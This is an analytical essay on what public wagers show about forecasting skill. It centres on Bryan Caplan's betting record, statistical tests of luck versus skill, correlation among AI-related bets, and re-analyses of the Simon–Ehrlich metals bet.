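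Sumner also argued that the record should be taken seriously because very few public intellectuals have reported twenty bets. By contrast, tens of millions of Americans own shares, so a few dozen of them should beat the market twenty years running by luck. The strength of this argument depends on how many people have made such bets. If ten people had each made twenty public bets with an 80% chance of winning each one, there would be an 11% chance that at least one of them had a perfect record. With a hundred such people, the chance would be 69%.

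Sumner also thought several of the bets were hard. In 2008, Caplan bet that the price of gasoline would fall sharply over the next ten years, and Sumner thinks Caplan might have lost without the boom in shale oil. Caplan could also have lost his bet on the 2016 election if a few votes in the Midwest had gone the other way. In a later post on Econlib, Sumner called many of the bets lopsided, but he recalled a bet on Brexit where he would have taken the losing side.

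### Choosing opponents

The commentator Richard Hanania replied to Sumner that Caplan picks his opponents. Hanania wrote that winning at even odds would be impressive against a market or a consensus of experts, but less so against someone whose prediction stands out as foolish. *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, a statistics blog post written when Caplan's record was 23–0, makes a similar point more favorably, crediting him with good judgment about which bets to take.

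A reader of that post pointed out that Caplan has never published the number of bets he turned down. Another thought he found opponents only because the stakes were so small. Someone who enjoys announcing that the euro will collapse may be willing to risk $20 on it, even if they privately think the chance is well below half.

We should therefore compare Caplan with an ordinary careful person who bets only against claims that seem absurd, rather than with someone who tosses a coin before each bet. If such people win 95% of the time, about one in three of them will have a perfect record after twenty bets. Caplan's streak would then show that he is good at spotting absurd claims, which is a real skill but a narrower one than knowing what will happen.

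Not all of Caplan's opponents were weak. Cowen and David Henderson are both accomplished economists. Henderson bet Caplan $100 that the share of young Americans in college would fall by more than a tenth by 2019. The share rose from 29.6% to 30.4%, and Henderson conceded in Econlib's *I Lose a Bet with Bryan Caplan* that he had "lost spectacularly".

In *Why I Think I Win My Bets*, Caplan also denies that he wins by taking whatever side a betting market would take. Most of his bets had no market to copy, so he had to work out the odds himself. He thinks consensus views on interesting questions tend to be "innumerate and paranoid". His answer to the charge of copying is fair, but it doesn't show how well he would do on questions he didn't choose.

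One way to find out is to give everyone the same questions. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes tournaments at the University of York in which every entrant submits probabilities for every match of the soccer World Cup, so nobody can skip the hard matches or wait for a foolish opponent. Caplan's oath would have a similar effect if he followed it to the letter, because he would have to bet on or retract every public statement, and his challengers would choose the bets. He could also trade in large financial markets, as one of Sumner's readers suggested, where the other side includes professionals.

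### What a loss would add

By January 2023, Caplan had won 24 bets in a row. Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) noted in March 2024 that he had yet to lose, and no settled loss has appeared since. But his exam bet with Barnett and his 2014 bet on global warming with the economist Yoram Bauman, both still open, look lost.

Bauman wins his bet with Caplan if the average global temperature for 2015–2029 is more than 0.05°C above the average for 2000–2014. Stand-Up Economist's *2026 update on my global warming traffic light bet* (2026) gives that threshold as 0.68°C above the twentieth-century average. The first eleven years averaged 1.01°C above it. For Caplan to win, the last four would have to average about 0.25°C below the twentieth-century average, more than a degree colder than the first eleven.

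A bettor who wins 95% of the time is about 1.19 times (0.95/0.80) as likely to win a given bet as one who wins 80% of the time, but the 80% bettor is four times (0.20/0.05) as likely to lose it. One loss on his record would therefore cancel about eight wins as evidence for the 95% rate over the 80% rate, and two losses would cancel about 16.

| Record | Odds factor for 95% over 80% |
|---|---|
| 20–0 | 31 |
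| 19–1 | 6.5 |
| 24–0 | 62 |
| 24–2 | 3.9 |

The second row is plausible. Britain left the European Union on January 31, 2020. If Parliament had moved slightly faster and Britain had left five weeks earlier, Caplan's record would have been 19–1, and that one loss would have removed most of the evidence that he is better than an ordinary sensible bettor. Even a 24–2 record, though, would be more than ten thousand times as likely for someone who wins 80% of the time as for someone who bets by flipping a coin.

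Those factors give every loss the same weight, which is a little unfair to Caplan. Bauman gave him odds of 3 to 1, so he risked $333 to win $1,000 and needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. Someone who takes many good bets at those odds should expect to lose most of them. The exam bet was at even odds, and Caplan had announced a base rate of 95% in his favor, so losing it would count more against him.

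Both losses would also come from the strategy that produced the wins. Caplan usually bets that a dramatic change won't happen or that a recent trend won't last, and he did the same with warming and AI. A long record of winning such bets is weak evidence of how the strategy will do when the change is real, because the record includes few such cases. When he reached 21–0 in August 2020, Caplan acknowledged that his good judgment hadn't let him foresee the pandemic or the stock market's recovery.

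### How many bets it takes

Caplan agrees that one bet shows little. His *What a Bet Shows* compares a single bet to a tennis match, which the weaker player may win, and a betting record to a player's ranking. When he wrote it, he had won 14 bets and lost none. Tennis rankings work because players play hundreds of matches, but few people make that many bets.

Suppose a bettor wins 60% of her bets at even odds. That is an excellent rate, which earns her an average of 20 cents for every dollar she risks. We want to tell her apart from a coin-flipper, and we accept the error rates researchers often use, a 5% chance of calling a coin-flipper skilled and a 20% chance of missing a bettor who really does win 60% of the time. On a bell curve, those error rates correspond to 1.645 and 0.84 standard deviations, and the number of bets we need is:

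((1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 152

We would call her skilled if she won at least 86 of 150 bets. She would win that many about 77% of the time, compared with about 4% for a coin-flipper.

Likelihood ratios give much the same result. Each win is 1.2 times as likely for her as for a coin-flipper, and each loss is 0.8 times as likely. If she wins 90 of 150 bets, as we would expect, her whole record is about 20 times as likely for her as for a coin-flipper. The number of bets needed to show skill falls quickly as a bettor's success rate rises, so someone only slightly better than chance needs far more.

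| True win rate at even odds | Independent bets needed to rule out coin-flipping |
|---|---|
| 55% | About 620 |
| 60% | About 150 |
| 70% | About 37 |
| 80% | About 15 |

Caplan's 24 wins easily pass this test, but as we saw, coin-flipping is the wrong comparison for him. At the same error rates, it takes about 30 bets to distinguish a 95% winner from an 80% winner, and the bettor has to win at least 28 of them. Caplan has made almost that many bets in about sixteen years. At his pace of one and a half bets a year, a bettor with a 60% win rate would need a century to be distinguished from a coin-flipper.

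Probability forecasts carry more information than wins and losses, but it still takes many of them to tell skill from luck. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* simulated a thousand contests between a forecaster who gave the true probabilities and one who gave the same probabilities with random errors added. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the gap between them was statistically significant less than half the time. Few people have published 100 scored forecasts about AI. Because a few good results can come from luck, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) defines forecasting skill as strong performance relative to others across many questions, not a single brilliant call.

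### One surge, many bets

The sample sizes above assume independent bets, but bets on AI aren't independent. The three wagers in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* are an extreme case, because a single series of output figures will settle all of them. If explosive growth doesn't happen, the three sceptical wins should count as one result, with a factor of 1.6. Treating them as independent would mean multiplying three factors of 1.6, which gives an incorrect factor of about 4.

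Barnett's two losses on the milestone list have the same problem, since both resulted from the same improvement in language models. Bauman also made his climate bet with Tabarrok, for $200 against $1,000, and the same temperature readings will settle both bets. In his inventory, Caplan sensibly counts the European Union bet as one win, though he beat both Steyn and Henderson on it.

Bets on different AI questions can be linked almost as closely. A better training method may raise exam scores, solve mathematics problems and increase revenue within the same few months. Suppose someone with no insight bets on fast progress in 20 contests, at even odds. Each bet has a 90% chance of winning if AI progresses quickly and a 10% chance if it doesn't, and the two cases are equally likely. She will win at least 18 of her 20 bets about a third of the time. If the bets were independent, each with a 50%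 chance of winning, she would do so about once in 5,000 attempts.

Statisticians adjust for this by working out an effective number of bets. If every pair of bets has the same correlation *r*, then *n* bets tell us as much about a bettor's win rate as this many independent ones:

effective number of bets = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

| Correlation between bets | 20 bets are worth | 150 bets are worth |
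|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 150 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.4 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

With a correlation of 0.3 between bets, adding 130 bets to the first 20 adds about as much evidence as a third of one independent bet. Someone who wants to build a convincing record on AI should therefore spread the bets over different periods and different causes of progress, and include questions that fast laboratory progress alone wouldn't settle.

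If AI progress was fast and the bettor in the example said it would be, she was right about an important question. She should get credit for that once, because her other nineteen bets mostly repeat the same prediction. The same would apply to sceptics who bet against many AI milestones during a slow period.

Caplan's first twenty wins cover gasoline prices, elections, unemployment and European politics, so they are probably much less correlated than a set of AI bets. Several of his open bets depend on AI, however, so their outcomes are probably correlated. If AI progress stalled, he would have a good chance of winning five of them: the exam bet, both bets against explosive growth and both bets against the end of the world.

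### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

The best-known public wager shows how much people can read into a single result. In the 1970s the biologist Paul Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb*, argued that a growing population would make resources scarcer. The economist Julian Simon expected the opposite, because he thought high prices would lead people to use less, find new supplies, invent substitutes and recycle, until prices ended up lower than before.

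Simon offered to let Ehrlich choose any raw materials and any period longer than a year. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, picked copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a ten-year period starting in the autumn of 1980. The bet was on a basket of the five metals worth $1,000 at the start. If its price rose faster than inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it fell behind, Ehrlich would. *Better lucky than good* therefore treats the bet as a short sale, in which Simon sold the metals without owning them. Ehrlich could lose no more than the value of the basket, but Simon's possible loss had no limit.

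In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?* reports that the basket's real price fell by 36%. In 1990 dollars, 36% of the original $1,000 is roughly the amount of the cheque. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026) notes that people have cited the result ever since as evidence that environmentalists are misguided doomsayers.

In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) tested how Ehrlich and Simon's bet would have turned out if it had started in a different year. They simulated buying the same five metals in every year from 1900 onwards and tracked the inflation-adjusted price for ten years. Ehrlich would have won 60 of the 98 bets (61.2%), with an average return of 10.5%. He would also have won 59% of bets lasting 25 years. The decade of the actual bet was one of the fifteen worst for him in the whole record.

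HumanProgress, a website that documents improvements in living conditions, replied by measuring how long an American blue-collar worker must work to buy each metal. It divided the metal's price by hourly pay and extended the data to 2019. With these changes, Simon wins 54.2% of the time. The original contract was void if the United States was at war in late September 1990, so the website also removed the years of five wars, including Vietnam and the War on Terror. Simon then wins 69.9% of the time.

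The choice of measure explains much of this disagreement. Pay rose enormously over the century, so a metal's price can rise faster than inflation while a worker needs less time to earn the money for it. Working time is a sensible measure of abundance, and perhaps closer to what Simon cared about, but he and Ehrlich bet on inflation-adjusted prices. Kiel and colleagues have the better answer under those terms.

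Both percentages are less reliable than they look because the bets overlap. A bet starting in 1950 and one starting in 1951 share nine of their ten years, so they will usually have the same winner. The period from 1900 to 2007 contains only ten separate decades, and Simon would have won five of them, according to an earlier count that Kiel and colleagues quote. Ten cases are too few to distinguish a 60% chance from an even one, so it's hard to say whether either man had the better side in advance.

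### The event, the bettor and the theory

Simon's win shows that the real price of those five metals fell between 1980 and 1990. It is only slight evidence that he had better judgment than Ehrlich, because it was a single bet. Simon gets some extra credit for letting Ehrlich choose the metals and the dates, which Caplan's critics would like bettors to do more often.

The third claim is that Simon's wider theory was right. Judging it requires the probability of the result under each theory. Simon expected temporary price rises and always admitted that he could lose, according to Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet*. Suppose prices had a 60% chance of falling over a decade under his theory and a 25% chance under Ehrlich's. The result would then favor Simon's theory by a factor of 2.4, and a reader who had thought the two theories equally likely would now give Simon's a 71% chance. People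 cite the bet with far more certainty than that.

Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, thinks even this is too generous. He argues that prices reflect how scarce one kind of resource is compared with others, and are a poor measure of how much is left overall. If all resources were running down together, the prices of these five metals might not rise. The result could then be about equally likely under both theories, and the ratio would be close to 1. Lawn concludes that both men were unskilled and Simon was lucky.

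Ehrlich's offer of a rematch had a similar weakness. He and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider listed fifteen trends they expected to worsen between 1994 and 2004, such as carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, air pollution in Asia and the gap between rich and poor. Simon refused because he thought the trends had too little to do with human welfare. Bet On It's *Truth Serum* describes a study that largely defends Simon. He would have expected to lose many of the fifteen bets even if his theory was right, since he also expected poor countries to pollute more while they industrialised. Ehrlich might therefore have won all fifteen without giving anyone reason to doubt Simon's theory.

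Caplan, by contrast, nearly lost a bet with Steyn, who had predicted that the European Union's contradictions would soon tear it apart. They agreed to use the departure of one large member as the test. After Britain voted to leave in 2016, Steyn declared victory, and several of Caplan's friends told him to concede. He refused because Britain hadn't officially withdrawn. One of his readers later argued that losing would have been more of a technicality than refusing to concede, since the union wasn't collapsing. Another thought one departure was a very bad proxy for collapse.

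After the milestone bet, Barnett himself treated these claims differently. Measured from 2023, his expected wait for exam-passing AI fell from about seven years to two, a drop of roughly 70%, while his expected wait for AI that radically transforms human life fell by about half, from about 47 years to 24.

The second date moved much further in calendar years, so Barnett didn't ignore the evidence. It moved less in proportion because he had bet on test scores, which bear directly on exam-passing AI. A transformation of human life also depends on regulation, wars and other possible delays, and the bet gave him no evidence about those. He said that his basic model hadn't changed. An opponent could reasonably answer that AI had just overcome one of the obstacles sooner than he expected, and that he should be less sure about the rest.

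It is hard to settle from forecasting records how far such an argument should go, since the 2022 tournament showed no clear link between people's short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk. A person can be wrong about benchmarks but right about what they lead to, or right about benchmarks for years but wrong about what they lead to. Similarly, one reader of the statistics blog imagined a climate-change denier who makes a steady profit from carefully worded climate bets while being completely wrong about the climate.

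### What a single bet does achieve

Caplan and Cowen have argued for years about whether people can learn anything from bets. According to Caplan's *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option*, Cowen thinks bets have no value as evidence. Caplan claims only that an isolated bet provides some evidence, makes people clarify what they mean and gives them more to lose if they are wrong.

The second of these benefits comes before a bet is settled. Once money was involved, Steyn's talk of collapse shrank to one country leaving within twelve years. A reader of the statistics blog reports that when people call something certain, he asks them to risk $100 against his $10. Their odds then move much closer to even, and he concluded that people often say "a sure thing" when they mean about 70%.

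A bet also leaves a record that neither side can quietly change. Caplan lists all his bets in a public spreadsheet, including the ones he is losing, and one Econlib reader values it as "a great paper trail of things that it was normal to believe". Historians will be able to see how little a well-informed economist expected of AI in January 2023.

Some bettors publicly change their minds after losing, as Litt and Caplan both did about AI, but losing doesn't guarantee this. Hugh Ellsaesser, a sceptic about global warming, lost $100 to the climate scientist James Hansen when 1990 was the warmest year on record. Donella Meadows quotes him as saying, "I think he lucked out." That wasn't an absurd conclusion to draw from one warm year.

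After losing the unemployment bet, Cowen complained that betting puts the winner in a celebratory mood, which worsens the discussion and discourages him from examining his own reasoning. Caplan answered that nobody has time to listen to every pundit, so people need some way to rank them. But ranking them requires a long record, and most people who bet on AI have made only one or two bets.

Bauman once suggested to Caplan that the stakes of their bet double every year until one of them gave in, which would have shown more about changes of mind. Caplan declined. If he had accepted, his $333 would have grown to about $680,000 after eleven years. He would surely have conceded long before that, and everyone could have looked up the year he did.
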